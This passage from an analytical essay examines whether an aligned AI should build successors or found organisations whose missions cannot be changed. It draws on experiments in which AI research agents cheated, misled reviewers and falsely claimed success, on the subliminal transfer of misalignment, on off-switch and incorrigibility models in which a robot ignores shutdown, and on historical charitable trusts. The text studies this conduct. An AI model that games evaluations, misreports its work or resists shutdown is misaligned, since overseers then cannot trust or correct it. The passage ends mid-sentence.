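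Other cases look more like accidents. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on a file that was labelled "train" but actually contained the test questions. In another run, it noted early on that it must not use OpenAI's models to generate training data, but did so several hours later. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the agent could see. An aligned agent could make either mistake. Its operator would get an inflated score, and checking the agent for bad intentions would not reveal the problem.

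In the experiments on the ten faults, Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In ten, it built training data to imitate a test, and in eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer about what it was doing. Some attempts did more than one of these. Only one flagged attempt reached the top three for its fault, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

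The 2.4% figure covers only the cheating that the monitor recognised. Claude Opus 4.8 made the final decision on each suspicious case, so it was judging copies of itself and may have shared their blind spots. Chen and colleagues list cheating by the automated researcher as their third danger, and note that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. Wen and colleagues had less success keeping their agents honest. Some agents worked out the correct answer to a test question by changing only that answer and checking whether the overall score rose. None of the researchers had predicted their agents' tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers blocked the first.

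AIs seem to cheat much more often when they cannot complete a task honestly. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default on impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's report that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. These figures measure different behaviours, so they do not show which model is more honest. They are also weak evidence about ordinary work, where most tasks have a solution.

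They do matter for building a successor, because there may be no known way to make a particular successor safe. An agent that won't report failure would then be dangerous. An aligned agent would report it if it realised it had failed, but the agent that argued its detector could not exist had misunderstood its own failure.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An AI can also pass on a trait through training data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) call this subliminal learning, in a paper of that name. They told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then removed everything except the numbers and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

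Misalignment can pass from teacher to student in the same way as harmless preferences. Cloud and colleagues also used a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. Students trained only on numbers it generated sometimes gave misaligned answers too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

This happens because the teacher and student start with the same weights. Training moves the teacher's weights in some direction, and when the student learns to imitate the teacher's output, even on an unrelated subject, its weights tend to move the same way. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for a single, sufficiently small training step. In their experiments, the trait generally did not pass between models built on different base models.

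Later work suggests that the effect is real but fragile. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) traced it largely to a few places in the data where teacher models with different preferences would have written different things. Rewording the prompts usually suppressed it.

These researchers gave their teachers the traits on purpose, so they did not measure how often this happens by accident. They also did not show that a subtle misunderstanding of an operator's wishes can spread in this way. Much of what an aligned teacher passes on may be welcome. But an aligned AI that writes training data for a successor built on the same base model could also pass on a quirk that nobody has noticed, and neither the AI nor its operator would find it by reading the data. Building the successor on a different base model would probably prevent this, though the successor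 could still learn any mistakes visible in the data.

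## What can go wrong when an AI founds an organisation whose mission cannot be changed?

Researchers can run experiments on AIs that train other AIs, but they can't wait a century to see how an AI's charter turns out, so the evidence about founding unchangeable organisations is mostly historical. People have long founded organisations with fixed purposes, and courts have kept detailed records of what happened to some of them. The founders were all human, so applying their cases to an AI founder requires inference.

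An organisation has a mission lock when a legal or technical arrangement stops anyone from changing its purpose. It is also irrevocable if its founder can't dissolve it or take back what she gave. Suppose she gives $10 million to an irrevocable, locked trust that teaches children in her town to swim. If the town's last pool closes, she can't recover the money or have the trustees teach chess instead.

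### Ways to fix a purpose

In a charitable trust, a common legal form, the founder hands property to trustees, who must use it for the purpose in the founding document, even long after her death. Lawyers call this the problem of the "dead hand", as Dale explains in *The Buck Trust* (1987). A company or association can do something similar with an entrenched charter, in which some clauses are harder to change than the rest. The charter might forbid changing the purpose, or require the consent of every member or of an outside body.

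A founder can also use self-executing code, such as a program on a blockchain (a shared record that many computers maintain together). The program can hold money and pay it out under set rules without relying on a trustee, who could refuse to follow them.

The newest possibility is to staff the organisation with AIs that enforce its founding text. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a related legal form, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which people would own and AIs would run. The owner would give an AI manager a secure digital certificate, and the law would recognise only actions that carried it. The manager could pass limited permissions to other AIs. This would be a large legal change. Delaware, for example, requires corporate directors to be natural persons.

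The A-corp is meant to make clear who or what is answerable when an AI does harm, and it keeps its human owners. But a founder who wanted to lock an organisation's mission could use a similar structure without the owners. Arbel and colleagues expect badly governed A-corps to waste their resources and fail, so that the survivors pursue coherent goals, but those goals could still be bad.

Founding such an organisation resembles building an AI. The founder sets a purpose in advance, much as a developer chooses a training objective, and gives discretion to trustees or AIs who will face situations the founder never imagined. After a certain point, the founder can't change the purpose or take back that discretion. If the founder is an AI working for an operator, it may also misjudge what the operator wants, and the charter would make that mistake permanent.

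### A purpose that works but does too little good

Beryl Buck was a wealthy widow in Marin County, just north of San Francisco. She made five wills between 1961 and 1973, and each set up a charitable foundation that could spend its money only in Marin. When she died in 1975, her main asset was 69,156 shares in a small oil company, for which her estate took a tax deduction of about $11.7 million. In 1979 Shell bought the shares for $253 million, more than twenty times as much. By early 1987, according to Dale, the trust was worth about $450 million.

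Marin was the second-wealthiest county in the United States. The San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the trust's income, served five counties but gave far more to Marin than to the other four combined, as it recalls in *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust*. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that critics complained about a bicycle path in a rich suburb, houseboat berths bought with money for low-cost housing, and a grant for French gardening lessons.

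The foundation had two ways to change the restriction. Its own rules gave its distribution committee a "variance power" to alter the purpose of a gift, but only by a unanimous vote. In January 1984 four members voted to use the power, two voted against and one abstained. The foundation then asked a court to apply the doctrine of cy-près, from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible". Under this doctrine, a court can redirect a charitable gift if two conditions hold:

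- The original purpose has become impossible, impracticable or illegal to carry out.
- The donor also had a more general intention to give to charity.

Mrs Buck's general intention was clear, partly because a lawyer had added a clause to protect the gift's tax deduction. The foundation argued that spending the money in Marin was "impracticable" because the money could do more good in poorer counties nearby. Nobody seriously argued that spending it in Marin was impossible or illegal. After nearly six months of trial, the foundation gave up and resigned as trustee. In August 1986 the judge ruled that cy-près did not apply. The trust paid more than $12 million in lawyers' fees. A new body, the Marin Community Foundation, took over in January 1987, as it describes in *Our History*.

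Some newspapers blamed the judge's decision to exclude evidence about the needs of other counties. Dale disagrees. He thinks the foundation needed to change the law from the start, which meant appealing to a higher court, and nobody appealed.

On that reading, cy-près lets courts change a purpose that trustees can no longer carry out, but not one that they can still carry out and that does much less good than a slightly different one would. Marin could always find uses for the money. The foundation's own director wrote in 1983 that worthwhile requests there exceeded the trust's income and would do so for at least five more years. A mission that is slightly wrong may therefore be harder to correct than one that fails completely.

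It is also hard to say whether this mission was wrong, because nobody could ask Mrs Buck what she would have wanted. John Simon, a professor at Yale, argued that she might have wanted to share an unexpected fortune with Marin's neighbours. Her lawyer, John Elliott Cook, insisted that she would have kept the money in Marin however much there was, and the court agreed with him.

Cook's position was close to the one an aligned AI would be in. He was her friend and neighbour and the main author of her last will. But he said he never knew of the foundation's variance power, never discussed it with her, and would not have recommended the foundation if he had known. He knew that she thought the shares were worth much more than their market price, yet the will did not state whether the Marin restriction should hold if she turned out to be right.

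An AI might well have done better. It could have read the foundation's rules in seconds and asked Mrs Buck hundreds of questions, such as what she would want if her gift grew to $100 million or $1 billion. But it could have asked only about changes it thought of, and nobody could amend the charter if something else changed.

### Franklin's two hundred years

In a 1789 addition to his will, Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. Managers in each city were to lend the money at 5% interest to married craftsmen under 25 who had served an apprenticeship there, and two citizens had to guarantee each loan. Franklin expected each fund to reach £131,000 after a hundred years. The city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another century. He expected the remainder to grow to £4,061,000, which the city and the state would divide.

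Franklin's arithmetic was correct, since £1,000 at 5% grows to about £131,500 in a hundred years, but he assumed that the managers would always find suitable borrowers. Boston's managers found them at first, but by 1836 they had less than 6% of the fund out on loan, and by 1866 less than 1%. They made their last loan in 1886, according to the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts' *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1960). Guarantors had become hard to find, and few young men still served formal apprenticeships. The managers Franklin had named also included Boston's selectmen, whose office ended when the town became a city in 1822.

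In 1894 the Boston fund stood at $431,396. It had grown by about 4.5% a year instead of the 5% Franklin had assumed, which left it about a quarter short of his target. After the city took its share, about $102,000 remained for the second century. By early 1993 that had grown to almost $5 million, or about 4% a year. At 5%, it would have been nearly $13 million. Yenawine (1995), in *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue*, puts the combined value of the two cities' trusts in 1991 at $6.5 million, against a forecast of $36 million.

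The two cities also interpreted the same instructions differently. Boston's managers kept most of their fund with an insurance company for a century, while Philadelphia's continued lending to individuals, mostly for home mortgages in the last fifty years. Boston ended up with more than twice as much money, but Yenawine told the Philadelphia columnist DeLeon (1993) that he thought Philadelphia had come closer to what Franklin wanted.

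Both cities could cite the text in support of their choices. Franklin wanted the money both to help young craftsmen and to grow. He expected the loans to do both, so he had no reason to say which aim mattered more. A charter can seem complete until two of its aims conflict, and sincere trustees may then settle the conflict in opposite ways.

People inside and outside an organisation may also try to capture it, turning it to their own purposes. The Christian Science Monitor's *Benjamin Franklin bankrolled 200 years of small business loans* lists "plain old graft" among the failings in the two cities. But capture doesn't require dishonesty. In 1908 the state made the managers of Boston's fund into a corporation that ran a technical school, which the city had built with the first century's money. Fifty years later, the state passed a law offering to end the trust early and give the whole fund,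 worth about $1.6 million, to the school, and the city agreed.

The school was good and needed the money, and the managers may have believed that Franklin would have approved. But they were asking for money in their care to go to an institution they ran. They argued that the trust's only real purpose was to make loans, and that this had become impossible. The court refused their request in 1960 because it thought Franklin had also meant to leave gifts to the people of 1991.

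### A charter made of code

A founder who distrusts trustees may be tempted to do without them. The DAO, an investment fund launched in 2016, was designed to run without trustees, as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. Investors put in about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency. The fund's terms gave the code priority over any description of it in ordinary language.

When an investor withdrew money, the code mistakenly paid her before reducing her balance. On 17 June 2016 an attacker exploited this with a second program that responded to each payment by requesting another before the balance changed. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. A human trustee would have realised that nobody had meant to allow this, but The DAO had no trustee with the power to stop the payments.

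The rules happened to prevent the attacker from spending the stolen ether for several weeks. In July most of Ethereum's users switched to an altered version of the blockchain, which let the investors recover their money. A minority objected that this defeated the purpose of fixed code, and kept the original blockchain running as Ethereum Classic.

The lock failed only because the people who maintained the underlying system agreed to override it. They could do so because the loss and the remedy were both obvious, and they had a few weeks to act. A founder can't count on those conditions. In the Buck case, for example, people never agreed that anything had gone wrong.

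### How AI could stop a mission from decaying

The human weaknesses that spoiled parts of Franklin's plan also limit the damage a bad plan can do. Trustees of a cruel or foolish charter grow old, lose interest, quarrel, and quietly neglect its worst clauses. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove these limits and keep an institution pursuing almost any goal for millions of years, perhaps trillions.

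The argument assumes that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and that somebody is willing to invest heavily in stability. It covers what would be feasible, not whether anyone would do it. It has four steps.

1. **An institution could preserve its goals exactly.** Written texts record too little for this, since nobody can ask the authors of the Bible about a new technology. But founders could spend a long time explaining their goals to an AI, which could then judge new cases. Copies would protect the stored AI against random damage. If, for illustration, each of three copies had an independent 1% chance of corruption, the chance that most of them were corrupted would be about 0.03%. With five copies, it would be about 0.001%.
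2. **Its builders could make AIs that shared those goals.** Finnveden and colleagues think this easier than the general problem of alignment. The AIs would need only human-level ability, and a dominant institution could take its time, because it could keep rivals from using unaligned AIs.
3. **The institution could stop the goals from drifting.** AIs have to learn about the world, and learning might change what they want. The institution could reset them often to a tested state. For a hard decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original judge, brief each one differently and compare their answers. If some argument kept changing the judges' minds, it could keep that argument away from them.
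4. **Nothing outside would destroy it.** Copies all over the Earth would survive any local disaster. If the institution already had unrivalled military and economic power, its AIs could watch everyone else closely enough to prevent a revolt.

Finnveden and colleagues consider the first and last steps solid. They are less sure of the middle two because they can't show that they have found every possible source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since an institution could achieve that by letting everything stagnate. Over longer periods, an encounter with an alien civilisation is the most likely thing to disrupt that stability.

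A charity would not have the power that the fourth step requires, so a court or legislature could still stop it, but the first three steps could apply to it. Finnveden and colleagues discuss why past governments changed course, and two of the causes have close parallels in a charity. Leaders died and their successors had other views, and supporters the regime depended on turned against it. AIs don't age, and AIs that shared the charity's goals would have no reason to turn against it.

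The only serious attempt to change the Buck Trust's mission began because four of the seven people in charge came to doubt that mission. AI trustees devoted to the trust's founding text might never have had those doubts, or might have reported them as faults to correct.

Finnveden and colleagues ask what counts as drift and what counts as a proper response to new information, and answer that it depends on the goal. One of their tests is to summarise a well-informed AI's conclusions for a less informed copy and see whether the copy thinks the first AI has broken a rule it never wanted broken. This would catch an AI that had drifted. But a founder who had learned something important might fail the same test, since her earlier self might object to her new view. Unless the charter distinguishes learning from drift, its safeguards against drift will also hinder learning.

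Error correction protects the founding goals only against later changes. If the goals contained a mistake at the start, every copy would contain it too, so comparing the copies wouldn't reveal it.

A stored judge would still improve on The DAO's code. It would understand that nobody meant a withdrawal to pay out twice, and it could have told Boston and Philadelphia which of Franklin's aims came first. In the argument, though, the founders explain their own goals to the judge. If an aligned AI founded the organisation, the judge might learn the operator's goals from that AI and inherit any misunderstandings it had of them. Even a perfect judge would answer as the operator would have on the day she signed.

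### What a lock is good for

Still, locking a mission is not always a mistake. The Boston trust would have ended thirty years early if the state and the city had been free to agree on it. Everyone who could speak up in 1958 had a use for the money, and the people Franklin meant it for could not defend their interests. Because a court held the state and the city to his terms, the fund roughly tripled before it reached those people.

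Locking an organisation's mission can also make its promises to donors credible, and donors may give more readily if they believe nobody will redirect their gifts. In November 1986, just after the Buck trial, America's community foundations placed an advertisement promising donors that their gifts would always carry out the original purpose. According to Dale, the advertisement did not mention the foundations' variance powers. Many people feared that making charitable gifts easier to change would discourage giving, but Dale knew of no data on the question. He suggested looking at Britain, which had greatly widened its version of cy-près in 1960.

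The same reasoning applies to rivals who would both gain from a bargain but don't trust each other to keep it. For example, two AI developers might agree to slow down and share their profits, but each may fear that the other will break the agreement once it is ahead. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that such groups could build a compromise into AI systems they design together, and give those systems the power to enforce it. Neither side would then have to trust the other's future leaders. The researchers also say that some lasting stability may be necessary to protect basic rights, or to stop somebody else from making worse values permanent.

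Making a mission unchangeable seems safer when the mission is a narrow prohibition than when it is a broad aim. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an AI guarding against weapons of mass destruction need not treat every borderline case as its creators would have, as long as it stops the flagrant ones and rarely interferes with ordinary life. A mistake in defining the prohibition affects only borderline cases, whereas a mistake in a charity's purpose affects every grant, because the purpose directs all its spending.

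### Between permanent and changeable

Franklin's scheme had a sunset clause, a date when its restrictions would end. He gave the final sums to the city and state to use as they wished, "not presuming to carry my Views farther". A sunset clause limits how long a mistake can last. In the earlier example of the AI that was 90% sure its operator liked apples, fixing the choice for fifty years led to an average of 260 bad weeks. If the charter lapsed after five years, the average would fall to 26, assuming somebody noticed and corrected the mistake.

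Choosing an end date is difficult. Two hundred years was much too long for the loan scheme, which stopped working in Boston after 95 years. A short term weakens any promise that the lock was meant to support, because an opponent can wait for it to end. An end date also doesn't guarantee that the ending will go smoothly. The Boston trust expired in 1991, but its managers had to ask the court who should receive the money, and the court didn't decide until December 1993, in the second case called *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1993).

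An amendment rule lets people change the mission at any time if enough of them agree. Suppose a board has seven members who judge independently. Each has an 80% chance of supporting a good change and a 20% chance of supporting a bad one.

| Votes needed | Chance that a good change passes | Chance that a bad change passes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 97% | 3% |
| 5 of 7 | 85% | 0.5% |
| 7 of 7 | 21% | 0.001% |

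Requiring a unanimous vote blocks almost every bad change, but also about four in five good ones. The San Francisco Foundation's committee would have changed the Buck Trust if the rule had required four of seven votes, but not if it had required five.

These figures assume that the members judge independently. If the board consisted of seven copies of one AI that always voted together, a good change would pass 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, however many votes the founder required. For an amendment rule to work, an AI founder would need to fill the board with people, or with AIs that make different mistakes from one another and from the founder.

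The third option is to give an outsider the power to approve changes. This worked fairly well for Philadelphia's half of the Franklin money. In 1990 the mayor suggested spending it on a party, but a court instead appointed a lawyer, Gerard St. John, to make sure the final use of the money fit Franklin's intentions. On his advice, the judge decreed in 1993 that most of it should help recent high-school graduates into trades, crafts and applied sciences. The decree kept Franklin's idea of giving young people a start in skilled work but dropped the requirements about marriage and apprenticeship. DeLeon reported that it also provided for a committee to review the fund's purpose every decade or so.

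Outsiders can be slow and expensive, as the Buck case showed, and they may misunderstand the founder or be captured themselves. An operator whose AI sets up an organisation for her could act as the outsider during her lifetime, since she is the best judge of whether the AI understood her. The charter would have to name someone to take over after her death, and choosing that person well would again depend partly on the AI's judgement.

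A founder can combine these methods by making the mission harder to change in stages. Finnveden and colleagues observe that an institution need not be perfectly stable from the beginning. It could aim to last a few decades, then a few centuries, while its members became surer of their values. They give this as a reason why lock-in might be easy to start, but it is also a danger, because the mission may become permanent without anyone knowingly deciding that it should. A charter could guard against this by lapsing at the end of each stage unless people voted to renew it.

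Finnveden and colleagues also consider institutions that resist all change except through a few processes their founders endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This would fix the procedure for changing the aim, but not the aim itself. If an AI drafted the procedure, however, a mistake about who may vote or what counts as reflection would be as permanent as a mistake in a fixed aim.

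## Would an aligned AI decline, ask or wait?

An AI that cares about the outcome has a reason to be careful. It could decline to build a successor, ask its operator before making an organisation's charter permanent, or wait until it knew more. But it still has to judge how large the danger is and whether the benefits of caution outweigh its drawbacks, and it can misjudge both even with good motives.

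### What waiting is worth

Suppose an AI could build a successor today. There is a 95% chance that the successor would be sound, which is worth 100 units to the operator, and a 5% chance that it would have a hidden flaw, which costs her 1,000. On average, building now is worth

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45.

The AI could instead wait until any flaw would have shown, and build only if there is none. Waiting is worth 0.95 × 100 = 95, minus the value lost to the delay, so it is better if the delay loses less than 50.

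Now let the delay cost 20, and let the AI wrongly believe that the risk of a flaw is 1%.

| | Build now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI expects (1% risk) | 89 | 79 |
| What is true (5% risk) | 45 | 75 |

The AI builds at once. It wants the best for its operator and its arithmetic is correct, but its decision leaves her 30 units worse off on average.

More generally, if the risk is p, the loss if the task goes wrong is L and the loss from delay is c, waiting is better when p × L is greater than c. In the example, the AI should wait if it puts the risk above 2%. An AI can know that a task is dangerous and still wrongly go ahead if it underestimates the risk, as this one did.

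An AI that allowed for mistakes in its own analysis would do better. Suppose it thinks the risk is probably 1%, but sees a 25% chance that its analysis is wrong and the risk is really 17%. Its average estimate is 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 17% = 5%, so it waits.

Very high stakes also favour waiting. If a flaw would do 1,000,000 units of harm, the AI should wait whenever it puts the risk above 1 in 50,000. An AI that understood how bad the worst outcome was would have to be extraordinarily confident to go ahead. This is the best argument for expecting an aligned AI to hold back, but it assumes that the AI has recognised how much is at stake.

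Waiting is worthwhile only if it exposes enough flaws. If it exposed just 30% of them, it would be worth 95 − 35 − 20 = 40, which is less than building now. The AI must then choose between going ahead and declining. Declining is worth zero in the example, so going ahead is better on average until the risk reaches about 9%.

### The off-switch game

An AI can also ask its operator. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when an AI has a reason to do so. In its model, a robot that wants whatever is best for a human is considering an action worth U to her. Only she knows U. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and let her decide whether to switch it off.

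A rational human allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Deferring to her is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], the average value when every bad outcome counts as zero. Acting alone is worth E[U], the plain average. The first is never smaller than the second, and never below zero, so the robot expects to lose nothing by deferring. If it thinks the action could be either good or bad, it expects to gain. Free information likewise never hurts a rational decision-maker who can choose how to use it.

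In the successor example, if the operator could tell whether the successor was flawed, deferring would be worth 95 and acting alone 45. Even the AI that put the risk at 1% would defer, because it would expect to gain 10 from doing so. But it would go ahead without asking her if asking lowered the value of the outcome by 20. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) credits Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that the off-switch game's main results hold only if nothing of value is lost by getting human feedback. That condition fails if the operator needs months to review a successor.

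### When the human errs or knows less

People also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

Suppose the operator in the successor example judges correctly 90% of the time, whether the successor is sound or flawed. Deferring is then worth

0.95 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 80.5,

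still far more than 45. But the AI that puts the risk at 1% calculates that deferring is worth 88.1 and acting alone 89. It goes ahead even if asking is free, because it expects her to block too many good successors for each bad one she stops.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for the case where the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Its gain from deferring, compared with its next best option, is

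σ² × r − |μ| × q,

where r is the average rate at which the human's chance of approving rises with U, and q is the chance that she overrules what the robot would have done. A robot therefore defers when it is unsure and she is perceptive. When it is confident and expects her to interfere almost at random, it acts alone if μ is positive and switches itself off if μ is negative. Misplaced confidence can thus also lead an AI to decline a task without asking, when the operator would have been right to approve it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

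Designers could make a robot defer more by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this also makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They still recommend against overconfidence, which makes a robot hard to correct, and advise designers to represent the real uncertainty accurately.

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption. In their example, an operator wants to delete some files, and only she knows which version of the operating system she has. The AI has obtained some code for the job, and only the AI knows which version the code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

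| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Operator has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks but can't tell her which code it has, her best policy is to approve only if she has version 2.0, which gives an average value of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. If the AI instead runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. So an AI that shares the aims of a perfectly rational operator may do best by sometimes acting without asking her.

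If the AI could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself, and the average would rise to (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an AI can always defer to a rational human if it can tell her everything it has observed. But giving the human only somewhat more information, or letting the two exchange only a limited amount, can make the AI defer less.

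An AI that builds a successor is in a similar position, because it knows more about the successor than its operator does, while she knows more about her own wishes. Telling her everything would remove the difficulty in theory, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that she may be unable to evaluate it all.

### When the AI is wrong about what people want

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares two robots that take orders from a fallible human. One obeys every order. The other uses the orders to infer what she wants, then does what it thinks would serve her best. If the second robot's model of her is correct and it makes the best use of the evidence, it never does worse on average than the obedient one. In the long run, its advantage is larger when she errs more often.

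The result changes if the model is wrong. In simulations, a robot whose model left out some of the things the human cared about obeyed too rarely, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Suppose an AI thinks that only price and sweetness matter when H buys fruit, but H is allergic to apples. If she orders oranges, which are sourer and more expensive, the AI may think she made a mistake and buy apples instead. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, which is a safer mistake, and it still did better than the robot that always obeyed.

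Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot should obey at first while checking whether the orders fit its model, and keep obeying if they don't. In their simulations, a trial period of ten orders helped when the model was missing features and did no harm when it wasn't.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an error that this check misses. Suppose a human always picks the better of two actions, but the robot can't tell them apart, so it thinks it has predicted her perfectly. After the trial period, it does the worse one every time. Similarly, an AI that didn't distinguish helping Marin's residents from spending money in Marin might agree with a founder about every past grant and still write the wrong purpose into her charter.

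Carey also shows how such errors can defeat an off switch. In one game, a risky action is worth 2 to the human half the time and −50 the other half, while a safe action is always worth 1. The robot has a 10% chance of having a sign error in its goal, which makes it value the −50 outcome at +54. A robot with the error takes the risky action whatever the human orders. The human loses 50 in 5% of games, or 2.5 per game on average, which is more than she can gain from the other games.

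An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it. If designers force the robot to shut down on command, the human can gain 0.9 per game on average, but only if the robot can't avoid the situation in which the switch works. Carey also considers giving the robot a reward for shutting down, equal to what it expected to gain by continuing. The robot would then avoid the switch for even a trivial benefit, and the reward would not give it a reason to preserve the switch in other agents it created, including its successors.

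Carey notes that a false starting belief about what the human wants can cause the same behaviour as a wrong goal. A robot with the wrong goal is not clearly aligned, but an aligned AI may well have false beliefs. Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module that would work even if the rest of the system had serious errors.

Watching people more closely won't always correct a false belief about their wishes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that even a perfectly rational person's choice can leave an AI uncertain about her goal, if the same choice would also be best under another goal. For example, a donor who keeps a modest gift in Marin may want to help Marin whatever the sum, or only as long as the sum stays modest. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) suggests that in an AI that modifies itself, training for a narrow goal could also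 remove concepts such as consent or harm, so that the AI would treat corrections that depend on them as noise. The paper does not claim to have shown this in deployed systems.

An AI decides whether to ask based on the same beliefs that may be wrong. If it is certain that H likes apples, it sees no need to check before writing apples into her charter. A fixed rule to ask before any irreversible step would apply however confident the AI was, but the AI would still have to recognise which steps are irreversible.

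A fixed rule can be worth having even though it sometimes wastes time. In the successor example, a compulsory wait loses 10 units on average if the risk really is 1%, but gains 30 if it is 5%. The rule is therefore worth having if more than a quarter of the AI's 1% estimates should have been 5%.

### Would an AI fear its successor?

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that a more capable AI would threaten the less capable AI that built it for the same reasons that it would threaten people. The reasons are that being more capable doesn't give an AI better goals, almost any goal gives it a reason to acquire resources and protect itself, and nobody knows how to align it reliably. Salib therefore disputes the familiar argument that almost any AI that could improve itself would do so, because greater ability helps with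 almost any goal.

He imagines an AI that makes paper clips and builds a stronger AI to collect steel. The stronger AI starts to dismantle the hardware its creator runs on, and resists when the creator tries to stop it. Copying the first AI's goal into the second may not help, because if each AI gets credit only for the clips it makes itself, they will compete for the same metal.

Even if the two AIs shared a single measure of success, they might learn different goals from it. The first might come to care about bending metal, because bending produced paper clips during its training, while the second might find casting faster and come to care about that. Salib cites a real system that was rewarded for opening chests with keys. In training there were always more chests than keys, and the system learned to collect every key. It kept doing so when there were twice as many keys as chests. An AI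 can't easily copy its learned goals into a successor, because they are spread across billions of weights that neither it nor its developers can yet interpret.

Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which AIs gain three abilities: to improve themselves, to understand the risk of doing so, and to align the improved version with their own goals.

| Order in which the capabilities arrive | What the AI does | Initial danger to people |
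|---|---|---|
| Improve, understand, align | Improves at first, then pauses | Moderate |
| Improve, align, understand | Improves without pausing | High |
| Understand, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Understand, align, improve | Waits until it can improve and align | Low |
| Align, understand, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, understand | Improves as soon as it can | High |

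Salib thinks "understand, improve, align" is by far the most likely order, because easier capabilities usually come first. Most people can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He also argues that orders that begin with alignment are less worrying than they seem. They would be likely only if alignment were easier than improving AI, in which case people would probably soon solve it themselves. He therefore predicts that, if the choice is left to the AIs, progress will pause when they reach roughly human ability.

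Salib's reasoning also applies to an aligned AI, with one change. The AI wouldn't mind being replaced by something that served its operator better, but it would worry that the successor might serve her worse. However, Salib treats understanding the risk and aligning a successor as abilities an AI either has or lacks. The AI that put the risk at 1% understood it and still went ahead. An AI could also wrongly believe it had solved alignment, and would then improve itself as readily as one that had.

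When Salib wrote the paper, GPT-4 could explain the risks but was not very good at AI research. Agents have since become much better at it, and in the experiments described earlier they trained other models when researchers asked them to. This suggests that an AI that can explain the danger won't necessarily refuse the work. It doesn't refute Salib's prediction, because most of the models being trained were much weaker than the agents, and the agents were not deciding whether to replace themselves.

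An AI may also help to create its successor without deciding to. In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024), Salib said that the leading companies were deliberately building systems that could improve AI. He also pointed out that an existing model could contribute just by writing text to train the next one.

### Improvement without a new agent

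Critics object that an AI can become more capable without creating a new agent whose goals might differ from its own. It could run on faster chips, use better tools, learn more about the world or train narrow AIs for particular jobs. It could also make copies of itself that work on one task and are then deleted.

Salib answers some of this in the paper. He thinks copies of an AI might compete with each other, because an AI rewarded only for its own work will probably learn goals that refer to itself. He accepts that better hardware is a fairly low-risk improvement, but says people would have a good chance of noticing if an AI tried to build a chip factory. Running much faster might also change an AI's priorities, much as a human mind running thousands of times faster would find ordinary life unbearably slow.

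The worry about copies is weaker for an aligned AI, because if every copy is trying to do what H wants, none gains by defeating the others. But this means an aligned AI could find many improvements that looked safe, and after enough of them its operator might no longer be able to check its work.

Another objection is that an AI might learn to align successors with itself without sharing any human aims. It would then have no reason to avoid improving itself, even though this could endanger people. An AI with a simple goal might also find that goal easier to pass on than an AI trying to serve people's complicated and partly unspoken wishes. In that case, a cautious aligned AI would hold back for longer than its less scrupulous rivals. It isn't clear that simple goals are easier to pass on, since an AI that learned its goal in training may be unable to identify it, however simple it is. Salib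 hopes that a pause at human-level ability would give people time to solve alignment first, but acknowledges that they could waste this chance by building superhuman AIs themselves.

### Rivals and the price of delay

Christiano's well-calibrated AI would balance reliability against speed. When there are rivals, however, the right balance may be to hurry.

Suppose two developers each have an aligned AI that correctly puts the risk at 5%. As before, building now is worth 45, and for simplicity this value doesn't depend on what the other developer does. Waiting is still worth 75 if the other developer also waits. But if the other builds now, the one that waited falls behind and loses 60, so waiting is worth only 15.

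Both developers do best if both wait. But if one AI gives its rival a probability w of waiting, its own waiting is worth

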